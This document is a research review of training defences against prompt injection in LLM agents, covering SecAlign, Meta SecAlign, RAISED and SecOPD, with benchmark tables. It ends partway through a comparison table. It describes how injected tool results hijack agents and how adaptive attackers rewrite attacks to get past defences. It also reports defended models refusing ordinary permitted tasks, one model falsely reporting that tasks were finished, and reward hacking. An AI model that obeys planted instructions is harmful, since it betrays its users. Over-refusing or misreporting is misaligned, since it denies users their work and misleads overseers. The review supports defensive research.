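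SecAlign cut the success rate of the strongest optimised attacks on Llama-3-8B from 97% to 8%, compared with 45% for StruQ. On Mistral-7B, the rate fell from 89% to 1%, compared with 27% for StruQ. Answers on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, were as good after SecAlign training as before. In a second comparison, where 50% means matching the undefended Llama model, SecAlign scored 46.6% and StruQ 18.9%, so StruQ could greatly reduce performance even without any tools.

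Chen and colleagues tested SecAlign on only one benchmark with tool calls, InjecAgent. Attack success fell from 75.9% to zero, but InjecAgent doesn't check whether the agent completes the user's task. They also warned that each of their utility tests contained only one instruction, so they did not know how well SecAlign would work with several legitimate ones. Agents routinely receive more than one, because a developer gives them general rules and then a user makes a request.

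### The shortcut SecAlign learned

Their next paper, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), showed that the warning was justified. They applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B and tested the resulting model on AgentDojo. Benign utility fell from 59.8% to 6.2%, while attack success fell from 14.7% to zero.

In SecAlign's training examples, every injection came at the end of the data, so a model could reduce its loss by ignoring whatever instruction came last, without learning to distinguish trusted from untrusted text. In AgentDojo, the developer's rules come first and the user's request comes last. A model trained only on end-of-data injections returned an empty answer when a user asked it to adjust a rent payment according to a landlord's notice.

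The revised recipe, Meta SecAlign, places about half of the injections at the start of the data. It also replaces Alpaca's answers, written by an older model, with answers from the model about to be trained. That model's response to the clean request becomes the preferred answer, and its response to the injected instruction alone becomes the rejected one. This makes DPO less likely to change the model's general style. The table shows benign utility on AgentDojo for the 70-billion-parameter model.

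| Source of the training answers | Injections only at the end | Injections at the start or end |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| The model itself | 15.5% | 84.5% |

Chen and colleagues attribute a gain of 69 percentage points to varying the position, but that gain appears only when the model also supplies its own answers. Using GPT-5's answers instead gave 57.7% and weaker protection against injections.

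Meta SecAlign also adds an "input" role to the model's chat format, alongside the usual system and user roles, for untrusted data such as tool results. The program around the model assigns the role based on where the text came from, and the attacker can't change it. For an email assistant, the request to draft replies would go in the user role and every email in the input role, whether or not it contained an attack.

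### Meta SecAlign's results

The following figures compare each model before and after Meta SecAlign training on AgentDojo, using static attacks.

| Model | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% → 84.5% | 14.7% → 1.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 56.7% → 54.6% | 4.9% → 1.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3% → 42.3% | 3.4% → 0.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% → 87.6% | 26.7% → 2.2% |

The last three models each lost only one or two of the 97 user tasks. The large gain for Llama-3.3-70B is an exception. The undefended model often produced no usable tool call or repeated the same calls, and training fixed both faults, though Chen and colleagues could not determine why. The model's utility under attack also rose, from 43.4% to 79.5%. On WASP, a web-navigation test, it completed 62.2% of the clean tasks before training and 59.5% after, a difference of one task out of 37.

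These AgentDojo runs used prompt sandwiching as an extra safeguard. Without it, the trained Llama-3.3-70B still completed 79.4% of clean tasks, and attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 23% against the undefended model.

Training used 19,157 pairs made from ordinary text instructions, with no tool calls, but the protection carried over to agents, at least against static attacks. On a text-only test, the GCG attack succeeded against the trained 70-billion-parameter model in 47.1% of cases, compared with 98.1% before training and 53.8% with the original SecAlign. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks still work and that prompt injection is not solved.

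### Agents that fail at the first step

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested all three defences on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with a limit of ten steps per task. The models were small and already old, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each tool result had a 30% chance of containing an attack-like phrase. The first step came before any tool result, so outside content could not have caused a failure there.

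| Model | Valid first action | Refused at first step | Unusable first output | "Completed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| with StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| with SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Meta SecAlign (Llama-3.1-8B) | 94.8% | 0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.9% | 0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| with StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
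| with SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0% | 1.0% |

In one example, a user asked for the quarterly report in a documents folder. The undefended Llama model listed the files and found the report. The SecAlign version replied that it could not access files, although its instructions described the tools for doing so.

The program around the model treats a refusal or an unusable output as a recoverable error and prompts the model to try another approach. If the model gives the same response each time, it uses up its ten steps. Li and Zhao call this cascade amplification. A loop can also begin halfway through a task. One agent checked a bank balance correctly, then declined nine times in a row to make the transfer the user had requested.

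Such loops waste computing time, but they depend on the surrounding program as well as the training. A different program could stop after the second refusal or hand the task back to the user. Li and Zhao also set the models to always pick the most probable next token, which makes identical retries more likely than random sampling would.

The claimed amplification, a factor of 2.0 to 2.7 for SecAlign, is the defended model's timeout rate divided by the undefended model's. The completion and timeout rates add up to 100% in every row, so the factor is another measure of the drop in completion and does not show that retries made the drop worse.

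### What "completed" measures

Li and Zhao define a task as complete when the agent calls the finishing action with a correct result within ten steps. Under that definition, some runs should have finished with a wrong result and counted as neither completions nor timeouts. But completions and timeouts account for every run in all seven configurations. Their description of the retry program also counts wrong answers as recognised completions. The figures therefore probably show how often an agent stopped before the limit, whether or not its result was correct.

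Stronger models' scores also cast doubt on the claim that an undefended Llama-3-8B completed 86.6% of the tasks. In Chen and colleagues' tests of the same 97 tasks, Llama-3.3-70B completed 59.8% and GPT-5 completed 80.4%. The set-ups differed, but a small model from 2024 is unlikely to have beaten GPT-5 at tasks such as finding files and paying bills.

For StruQ on Llama, the 80.4% corresponds to 78 tasks, but the model produced a valid first action in only 22, so at least 56 of its completed runs began with a failure. Some of these may have recovered on a retry, although that would contradict the explanation that retries keep failing in the same way.

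Recovery can't explain all of them. In 40 runs the agent finished within two steps, so at least 18 of these began with a failed first step. The second step was the finishing action, so at least 18 "completed" tasks involved no successful tool call.

SecAlign on Mistral shows the opposite pattern. The agent started 52 tasks with a valid action but completed only one, so first-step failures explain less than half of its timeouts. Its 1.0% completion rate means it almost never reached the end of a task. The undefended Mistral model's 50.5% may include tasks that ended in wrong answers, so we can't tell from the drop how many fewer tasks the model finished correctly after training.

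The average number of steps is also inconsistent with the other data. For the undefended Llama model, Li and Zhao report an average of 5.32 steps. They also report how many runs ended after one or two steps, three to five, six to nine, and ten. Even if every run had taken the most steps in its range, the average would be only 4.8. In six of the seven configurations, the reported average is impossible given these counts. These errors don't affect the first-step results, which don't depend on judging whether the agent finished a task.

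### What the tested models had learned

The published training data for StruQ and SecAlign consist of single text tasks with no tool calls, and the StruQ paper says the method is not meant for open-ended, multi-turn chatbots. Training on such data could plausibly have weakened a small model's ability to produce calls in a fixed format. The undefended models had that ability, since their first action was valid in about 97% of tasks. But the lack of tool calls can't be the whole explanation, because Meta SecAlign's training data have none either and its models kept almost all of their AgentDojo performance.

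Li and Zhao's appendix suggests a more direct explanation, since it describes a SecAlign very different from the published one. This version's 30,000 preference pairs come from agent tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel. In their example, a user asks for the contents of a file that also contains a planted order to delete data. The preferred answer says the model can't execute instructions from the file, and never lists the contents. In the published SecAlign, the preferred answer would have completed the user's task.

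A model trained on many such pairs learns to refuse in situations that closely resemble AgentDojo. The first-step refusal rates of 46% and 47% therefore probably result from the chosen answers, and not necessarily from training models to ignore injections. Chen and colleagues had already found with StruQ that training on rejections makes a model reject clean requests. The description of StruQ also differs from the published method, which uses reserved tokens instead of XML tags and does not give instruction tokens double weight.

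If the appendix is accurate, the experiment tested new defences but gave them the names of existing ones. If Li and Zhao used the released models instead, the message format could have caused many of the failures. For Llama-3-8B, Chen and colleagues put the trusted instruction in the system message and the untrusted data in the user message. *The Autonomy Tax* prints an agent prompt with the tools in the system message and the user's task in the user message. A SecAlign model given that prompt would receive its task in the user message, where it had learned to ignore instructions.

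The study also has no model fine-tuned on the same material without the attacks, which would separate the effect of the defence from the effect of further fine-tuning in general. Li and Zhao did check whether the XML tags caused StruQ's unusable outputs. Their program removed the tags before reading each action, and the outputs they inspected by hand were mostly malformed in other ways. So StruQ's first-step failure is probably real for the model they tested, though its cause is unclear.

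The comparison for Meta SecAlign is flawed in a different way, because the model was built on Llama-3.1-8B but compared with Llama-3-8B. It scored 85.6%, one point below the baseline's 86.6%. In another run, with tool results in the input role, it scored 89.7%, three points above the same baseline. Nothing in these figures suggests that the training broke the agent, but we can't use them to measure precisely how much the training affected its performance.

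### Trigger words and the 289 attacks

Li and Zhao attribute the failures to shortcuts such as trigger words. If the attacks in a training set often contain "ignore", "override" or "bypass" and the harmless examples rarely do, a model can reduce its loss by reacting to those words instead of the text's purpose. It might then refuse to process a manual that explains how to override a timeout, but obey a politely worded harmful request.

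To test this, they used 61 harmless technical passages containing such words. The undefended Llama model refused none of them, StruQ refused 43 and SecAlign refused 15. SecAlign refused 14 of the 31 passages that also used security vocabulary, but only one of the other 30, so its refusals depended on the passage's subject. Every passage contained trigger words, so the test can't show what those words contributed. StruQ refused about 70% of each group, which is also consistent with a model that refuses almost anything technical.

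Models trained with the original methods are unlikely to rely on trigger words, because in 90% of the injected examples in SecAlign's published training data, the added text is just another ordinary instruction, like the question about dinosaurs. *Meta-SecAlign* documents a different shortcut, based on the position of an instruction.

The selection of attack prompts is more problematic. Li and Zhao first ran 1,000 prompts on six models, then selected 289 attacks for a harder test. They chose 160 because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had complied, and the other 129 because they had got past several defences. The undefended Llama model refused 82.7% of the selected attacks, StruQ 37.4% and SecAlign 26.7%. Choosing prompts by their outcomes largely guarantees such a gap. Li and Zhao say that the set is for studying kinds of failure and not for estimating overall performance,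 yet in their abstract they use the result to claim that defended models are less secure than undefended ones.

Scoring by refusal also tests the wrong skill. Many of the prompts are harmful requests from the user, such as deleting an account under the pretext of a software test. SecAlign assumes an honest user, and Chen and colleagues state that it does not stop jailbreaks. In other prompts, the user asks for a translation of text that contains a malicious command. SecAlign is meant to make the model translate the text without obeying the command, but the scoring counts any response except a refusal as a missed attack.

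The study still gives some reason to worry that the training weakens safety behavior the model learned earlier. The figures for Meta SecAlign seem to come from the unselected set of 1,000 prompts, since its false-refusal rate of 0.2% is impossible with only 61 passages. On that set, the base model refused 79.6% of attacks and Meta SecAlign refused 68.0%. But the appendix also gives 79.6% as Meta SecAlign's own score with the attacks in the input role, so one of the two 79.6% figures may be a mistake. Either way, a developer who fine-tunes a model against injections should check that it still refuses harmful requests from users.

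Li and Zhao also call the input role circular, because a system would have to detect an attack before it could mark the text as untrusted. An agent program can avoid this by marking every tool result as input, whatever it contains. The objection is stronger when a user pastes an email into their own message, since the program may not be able to detect where the email begins. Chen and colleagues accept that they can't protect a system that can't identify which parts of its input are trusted.

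When Li and Zhao did put tool results in the input role, Meta SecAlign neither refused nor warned about the planted phrases. The model is trained to ignore planted instructions without comment, so this could mean that the defence worked. Li and Zhao conclude that the defence did not respond, but they don't report whether the model followed the planted instructions.

### Which costs remain

Chen and colleagues have not replied to *The Autonomy Tax* directly, and the 2026 revision of *Meta-SecAlign* does not cite it. But the revision settles part of the dispute by confirming that the original SecAlign can ruin an agent. The fall from 59.8% to 6.2% is stronger evidence than Li and Zhao's completion rates because it comes from a much larger model and from AgentDojo's check of whether the agent achieved the user's goal. The recovery to 84.5% shows that training a model to ignore injections does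 not have to cause such a drop. On the three other models, the measured loss on AgentDojo was only one or two tasks.

AgentDojo is poorly suited to detecting some other losses of usefulness. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, and that the tool results seldom contain helpful instructions. An agent that ignores every instruction in its tool results can therefore still score well.

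In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured a related loss, in which a model discards text that the user needs. In one of their 1,168 cases, the task is to list every university named in a document that contains a planted question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the question answers "California". One that treats the question as data adds Stanford to its list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. Ordinary attack tests count the last two responses as equally safe.

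In these measurements, security is the share of cases in which the model did not answer the planted question, and fidelity is the share in which it did not ignore the question. SecAlign versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, which are also Meta SecAlign's base models, reached 99.3% security. Fidelity fell from 92.3% to 73.9% for the smaller model and from 96.5% to 71.0% for the larger one. This fidelity measure somewhat overstates how well undefended models do, because an output that only answers the planted question does not count as ignoring it. Of the 574 cases in which the undefended smaller model had answered the planted question, its SecAlign version processed the text properly in 54% and dropped it in 37%.

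*Meta-SecAlign* contains a result that seems to contradict this. The undefended 70-billion-parameter model gave a correct paraphrase 19.8% of the time when asked to rewrite sentences that were themselves instructions, and the trained model did so 78.9% of the time. The results probably differ because the tests do. The rewriting test gives the model only the instruction, while Hermon and colleagues embed the instruction in a longer document, where a model can omit one sentence and still produce a plausible answer.

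More training can reduce this loss as well. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a project page, describes a further round of DPO that ranked processing the text above ignoring it, and ignoring it above obeying it. In 273 document-editing cases of a kind left out of that training, SecAlign's fidelity rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, almost the undefended model's 83.9%, and security stayed above 99%. The team tried this on one 8-billion-parameter model. Its separate test of 252 tool-use scenarios found fidelity between 32% and 73%, but did not include the retrained model.

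## RAISED: keeping the original behaviour under attack

SecAlign uses preference pairs to train a model which of two answers to prefer when a document contains a planted instruction. The pairs set no direct target for documents without one. Dhouib and colleagues argued in October 2026 that this gap helps explain why defended agents can get worse at ordinary work. Their method, RAISED, trains the model to respond to a context containing an injection as the original model would have responded without the injection.

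### Drift on harmless questions

The team first measured how much defensive training changes a model's behaviour on questions unrelated to attacks. They trained three copies of Gemma-4-12B, an open-weight model, on the same 5,000 tool-use episodes with injections, using supervised fine-tuning for one copy, DPO for another and self-distillation for the third. Self-distillation, the method in RAISED, trains a copy to reproduce the original's probabilities. The team then tested each copy on 500 questions about general knowledge, science and arithmetic that the original had answered correctly. At each token of the original's answer, they compared the probabilities that the original and the trained copy gave to every possible next token.

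Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original gives token $v$ the probability $q(v)$ and the copy gives it $p(v)$, the forward divergence is

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}.$$

The forward divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the copy assigns less probability to tokens that are likely under the original. The reverse divergence swaps $q$ and $p$.

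| Training | Forward | Reverse | Forward, after 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Self-distillation | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Measured by forward divergence, self-distillation drifted 44 times less than supervised fine-tuning and 29 times less than DPO. A divergence of 0.044 at a single token could mean that the favoured token's probability fell from 0.90 to 0.79, whereas at 0.001 it would have fallen to 0.89.

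Self-distillation has an advantage on this test because it minimises the same forward divergence during training. The test also shows that the model's closeness to the original carried over from tool-use episodes to questions without tools. Dhouib and colleagues don't claim that drift makes a model less useful, and the test doesn't show it, since a model can also drift towards better answers.

### Stopping when a tool gives directions

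The second drawback is a change in behaviour. In the main example, a user asks an agent to change an account password and to finish the job without further help. The password tool reports that it has emailed a verification code. The original model opens the inbox, finds the code and completes the change, but a defended model stops and asks the user for the code.

Dhouib and colleagues blame an imbalance in the training. Defensive training constantly pushes the model away from following directions in tool results and seldom trains it to follow legitimate ones. The model can then reduce its loss through the shortcut of taking facts from tool results but never acting on their directions.

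Dhouib and colleagues present eleven harmless tasks of this kind, four from public tests and seven of their own design. The original models and their RAISED versions completed all eleven. The versions trained with SecAlign++, the recipe behind Meta SecAlign, left six unfinished, and those trained by supervised fine-tuning completed none. The team chose these cases to illustrate the problem and warns that they don't show how common it is. The shortcut also explains some failures less well than others. In six of the eleven tasks, the supervised model falsely reported that it had finished, which doesn't look much like distrust of the tool.

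Undefended agents stop at such points too. AgentDyn, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, each with at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent needs. The agents stopped so often to ask for confirmation, for example about an emailed code, that Li and colleagues told them to finish without asking. Some users would want the agent to stop there, because the code is meant to confirm that the account's owner approves. Stopping is clearly a fault only when the user has already told the agent to go ahead, as in the password example.

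### Learning from its own clean behaviour

RAISED has two stages. In the first, the original model writes its own training material. It invents a small simulated world with three to six working tools, a user request, and code that checks whether the request was fulfilled. The same model then attempts the task in a separate call. The program keeps an episode only if the model succeeds, and for tasks that change something, the check must fail at the start and pass at the end.

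Many of the prompts for these scenarios ask for tasks that the agent can complete only by acting on a tool's guidance. A tool may reveal a further step, an error message may name the record the agent should have used, or an apparently final action may turn out to be provisional. In some scenarios, the legitimate guidance is deliberately written to resemble an injection, so the model can't tell the two apart by tone alone.

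The model then writes the attacks in a separate call. Its prompt includes the tool result that will carry the injection, the available tools and a goal for the attack, but not the user's request. This matches the position of an outsider who can edit a web page but doesn't know who will read it. The process continues until there are 10,000 successful episodes for each model.

In the second stage, a copy of the model learns to match the original. For each token $i$ that the original wrote in an episode $\tau$, the program stores the original's next-token probabilities $q_i$, which it computed from the clean history. It then gives the copy a history $h'_i$, which contains injections in half of the episodes. The loss is

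$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\sum_i D\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big).$$

The target $q_i$ is the same whether or not the copy sees an injection. Training on clean episodes therefore keeps the copy close to the original, and training on injected episodes teaches it to make the same choices despite the planted text.

Suppose the email assistant is about to draft a reply. With a clean mailbox, the original gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct tool call and 0.1 to other reasonable steps. With an injection in one of the emails, the copy gives 0.4 to the correct call, still gives 0.1 to the other steps, and gives 0.5 to forwarding confidential mail, which the original would practically never do. The divergence is

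$$0.9\,\log\frac{0.9}{0.4} + 0.1\,\log\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.73.$$

Forwarding contributes almost nothing to the sum because its weight $q$ is practically zero, but training still makes it less likely. The update changes each option's score in proportion to $q - p$, which here raises the correct call's score by 0.5 units, lowers forwarding's by 0.5 and leaves the other steps unchanged. The updates stop once the copy matches the original. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct call would keep pushing its probability from 0.9 towards 1 and those of the other reasonable steps towards 0, even in a clean mailbox.

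Because the original never saw the injection, its answer doesn't warn about it, and the copy learns not to warn either. The user gets the drafts but doesn't find out that someone tried to hijack the assistant.

### Results on three models

The table compares each original model with versions trained with SecAlign++ and RAISED. Dhouib and colleagues trained each version three times and report the averages. All the attacks were static.

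| Model | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDojo: utility under attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| with SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| with RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 48.5% | 39.9% | 11.7% | 25.0% | 17.6% |
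| with SecAlign++ | 50.2% | 47.7% | 4.0% | 22.2% | 7.8% |
| with RAISED | 50.2% | 46.4% | 0.5% | 25.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.7% | 80.0% | 5.8% | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| with SecAlign++ | 88.7% | 84.2% | 1.9% | 70.0% | 1.5% |
| with RAISED | 87.3% | 84.1% | 0.9% | 68.3% | 0.1% |

On Gemma, RAISED stopped nearly all the attacks and lost about one harmless task on each test. SecAlign++ was equally secure but lost about seven of AgentDojo's 97 tasks and ten of AgentDyn's 60. The larger loss on AgentDyn fits the diagnosis, because every task there depends on helpful instructions from third parties.

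Gemma's utility under attack on AgentDyn was 55.5% both before and after RAISED, while attack success fell from 53.4% to 1.6%. Utility under attack counts completed user tasks whether or not the attack also succeeded, so before RAISED, Gemma must often have carried out both the user's task and the attacker's.

The heavy loss on Gemma seems to be specific to that model or to the way the team trained it, rather than a general effect of SecAlign++. With the same defence, Nemotron lost under three points on AgentDyn and none on AgentDojo, and Qwen did as well or better on both. Li and colleagues had also tested Meta SecAlign on AgentDyn, where it completed 55.0% of the tasks, compared with 10.0% for its base model, Llama-3.3-70B, though much of that gain may come from the repair of the base model's faulty tool calls.

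SecAlign++ also scored higher than RAISED on some tests without attacks. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks such as sending emails and scheduling meetings, Gemma's score rose from 55.9% to 66.0% with SecAlign++ and to 61.5% with RAISED. Dhouib and colleagues suggest that RAISED helped because its training episodes resemble WorkBench's multi-step tasks. But SecAlign++ gained more without any tool calls in its training data, so something else must explain at least part of the improvement. Gemma's average score on the paper's five harmless tool-use tests was 56.8% before training, 58.7% with RAISED and 59.6% with SecAlign++. RAISED is therefore more useful than SecAlign++ on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but not on tool use in general.

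The comparison depends partly on how long SecAlign++ trained. The team trained it on about 5,000 examples, half as many as RAISED and far fewer than in the original SecAlign++ recipe, because longer training damaged the models. On Nemotron, doubling the training cut attack success on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, almost level with RAISED. But scores also fell from 64.6% to 13.4% on MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and from 75.0% to 66.1% on a mathematics test. The score on HumanEval, a second Python test, hardly changed, so the drop on MBPP may reflect a change in how the model formats its answers more than a lost ability to program. RAISED stayed within about two points of the original model on all ten general tests.

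A developer might not need to train Qwen, which already resisted most of the attacks. Spotlighting, which only marks untrusted text in the prompt, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0.9%, the same as RAISED, and left benign utility slightly higher at 89.7%. On Gemma, the markers didn't help, and attacks succeeded 43.9% of the time. Spotlighting also failed against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search, so equal scores against static attacks don't imply equal security.

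### Training data or training method

RAISED differs from SecAlign++ in both its data and its loss. To separate the effects of the two, Dhouib and colleagues trained more versions of Gemma, some on a public collection of tool-use conversations with injections added. Attack success was at most 2.3% in every trained version for which they report it, so the versions differ mainly in benign utility.

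| Training data | Method | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | 73.2% | 17.5% |
| Public conversations | DPO | 79.1% | 48.6% |
| Public conversations | Self-distillation | 80.1% | 55.5% |
| Self-written, no emphasis on tool guidance | Self-distillation | 80.8% | 56.7% |
| Self-written | DPO | 82.2% | 55.6% |
| Self-written | Self-distillation (RAISED) | 83.5% | 60.0% |

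The data mattered about as much as the method. On AgentDyn, switching from DPO to self-distillation added 6.9 points with the public data and 4.4 with the self-written data. Switching from the public to the self-written data added 7.0 points with DPO and 4.5 with self-distillation. Most of this second benefit disappeared when the team stopped steering the scenarios towards tool guidance, so the choice of situations helped more than having the model write them itself.

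A developer who already uses DPO could therefore recover much of the lost usefulness by adding tasks that require the agent to follow a tool's directions. With the self-written data, DPO was only 1.3 points behind RAISED on AgentDojo, or about one task. The 4.4-point gap on AgentDyn is also uncertain, because results there varied by two to three points between training runs.

The 17.5% for supervised fine-tuning, which looks like the strongest argument against that method, may partly reflect its training data. Its target answers came from the public conversations, while DPO and self-distillation used Gemma's own outputs. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, had found that supervised fine-tuning works better when the model being trained supplies fresh answers than when the answers come from an older model.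 The table doesn't include Gemma fine-tuned on its own answers, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the method and how much from the source of the answers.

### Inherited errors

At best, RAISED makes a model behave as well under attack as the original does without one. If the original picks the wrong tool or invents a fact, self-distillation teaches the copy to do the same under attack. The success check removes episodes in which the original failed, but it can keep those in which the agent reached the right final state carelessly. The method also does not train a model to refuse harmful requests from its user, and Dhouib and colleagues say it is not a general safety measure.

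RAISED is a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same response with and without some irrelevant addition to its input. Irpan and colleagues used two such methods to make models ignore jailbreak wording and users' mistaken opinions. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the model already behaves badly without the addition. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they trained 108 models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

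The two methods from Irpan and colleagues' study cut reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task, by about 50 percentage points on average. They also increased sycophancy by 10 and 19 points. These sycophantic models already agreed with mistaken users on the clean prompts, so the training reinforced the fault. In Llama models with ordinary instruction training, consistency training hardly changed sycophancy on average. That is reassuring for RAISED, which starts from models of this kind, but Africa and Mani still advise developers to repeat their safety tests after consistency training instead of relying on earlier results.

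### Consistency training against adaptive attackers

Dhouib and colleagues limit their claims to static attacks. They did try PISmith, which trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, but in most configurations the attacker never succeeded, so it earned no reward and had nothing to learn from. The team rightly does not count this as evidence of security.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) provides more direct evidence on related methods. It compares the two forms of consistency training on five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The output-level form takes the model's answer to a clean prompt and fine-tunes the model to give the same answer when the prompt contains an injection. This form is more similar to RAISED, although it imitates one written answer,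 while RAISED matches all the next-token probabilities.

The activation-level form trains the model's internal states rather than its answer. It runs the clean and injected prompts through the model and penalises the squared distance between their states at every layer, but only at the last few tokens before the answer. These tokens, typically about six, are identical in both prompts. The penalty trains the model to begin reasoning in nearly the same state whether or not the prompt contains an injected instruction.

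For the adaptive test, Shah and colleagues trained a separate small attacker against each defended model, with about 19,200 attempts each. An attack succeeded if the answer began with a particular word unrelated to the user's task. The static figures below are averages over fixed attacks, while in the adaptive figures a case counts as broken if any of eight attempts worked.

| Model | Static: output-level | Static: activation-level | Adaptive: undefended | Adaptive: output-level | Adaptive: activation-level |
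|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0% | 0.2% | 100% | 80.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 0.7% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 59.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 17.8% | 34.2% | 90.9% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.6% | 39.3% | 100% | 57.4% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 3.1% | 2.0% | 100% | 98.1% | 96.3% |

On Qwen3-8B, the output-level method protected almost perfectly against static attacks but hardly at all against the adaptive one. Activation training held up better on four of the five models, though only barely on Gemma-4-E4B. Allowing eight attempts makes each defence look weaker than allowing one. If the attempts were independent, a 59.3% attack success rate over eight would correspond to about 11% per attempt, but a real attacker can also try again.

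Activation training also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 80.3% to 76.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 83.1% to 74.9% for GPT-OSS-20B. Shah and colleagues tested single prompts without tools and left agents to future work.

A more hopeful result comes from Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, whose team includes SecAlign's lead author. Like RAISED, SecOPD uses a frozen copy of the original model that sees only the clean input. The difference is whose text it trains on. RAISED follows the answer that the original wrote in the clean setting, so the trained copy never practises recovering after it has begun to obey an injection. In SecOPD, the model under training writes its own answer to the attacked input, and the frozen copy scores each token $z_t$:

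$$A_t = \log p_0(z_t \mid \text{clean input}) - \log p_\theta(z_t \mid \text{attacked input}).$$

Both probabilities also depend on the tokens already written. If the model under attack gives a probability of 0.5 to the first token of a forwarding call and the frozen copy gives it 0.001, the score is about −6.2, and training makes that token less likely. A token from the correct call, with a probability of 0.4 under attack and 0.9 in the clean setting, scores about +0.8. The same answer can therefore receive positive scores for the part that serves the user and negative scores for the part that serves the attacker, whereas basic reinforcement learning gives every token the same score.

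Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B in this way and then trained a PISmith attacker against each defence. With ten attempts per case, the attacker succeeded in 97.9% of cases against the undefended model, 94.0% against Meta SecAlign, 61.2% against reinforcement learning with a single score per answer, and 9.0% against SecOPD. A low rate could still mean that the attacker learned badly, since it gets fewer rewards to learn from when the model seldom fails.

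These adaptive attacks were on text tasks. On AgentDojo, Peng and colleagues used only static attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD and 5.5% against Meta SecAlign. Benign utility was 90.7% with SecOPD and 92.8% with Meta SecAlign, the same as without any defence. *SecOPD* also raises the problem that a monitor reading the model's reasoning may find no sign of an attack, because the model reasons as if there were no injection. *Erase the Injected Region* (2026) has since used a clean-input teacher for injections in images and other media.

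An adaptive test of RAISED would need an attacker with some initial success to build on. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a test on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Their program starts with existing attacks, plants each one where several user tasks will encounter it, and ranks the attacks by how many of those tasks they hijack. A language model then uses the ranking to write a new attack. The revised attacks succeeded 28% of the time against PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every static attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent.

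Ma and colleagues found that attacks worked much more often when the user left the agent to do whatever the content required instead of naming an action. RAISED deliberately keeps an agent willing to act on such content. An adaptive attacker could therefore present a harmful order as the next step of the user's own task, much like the message about the verification code. Some of RAISED's training scenarios prepare the model for this, but its results against fixed attack texts don't show whether the model can still tell the difference when an attacker keeps rewriting the message.

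## PIPETTE: when more training attacks gave a weaker defence

Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that adaptive attacks could defeat most of the published defences they examined. A natural response is to run an automated attacker against a model and train the model on every injection that works. In November 2026, researchers compared two collections of such injections and found that training on the larger one produced the weaker defence.

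### Two attackers and one model

Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran the experiment, and Zorz (2026) reports its results in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. The team used two published attackers, PISmith (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026, *PISmith*) and RL-Hammer (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025, *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*). Each is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections, and neither needs access to the target's weights.

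RL-Hammer uses the group-based reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath*. The attacker writes eight injections for each goal, such as unlocking a front door, and earns a reward for each one that makes the target take the intended action. Attacks on well-defended models earn almost no rewards to learn from, so Wen and colleagues train the attacker on an easy target and a well-defended one at the same time. An attacker trained against the small version of Meta SecAlign succeeded against it in 98% of InjecAgent cases, and against the 70-billion-parameter version in 99%. Fixed attack texts had succeeded at most 3% of the time against either version.

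The Waterloo team ran both attackers against Qwen3-4B on 560 training tasks. It then retrained one copy of the model on each attacker's successful attacks, again by reinforcement learning, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
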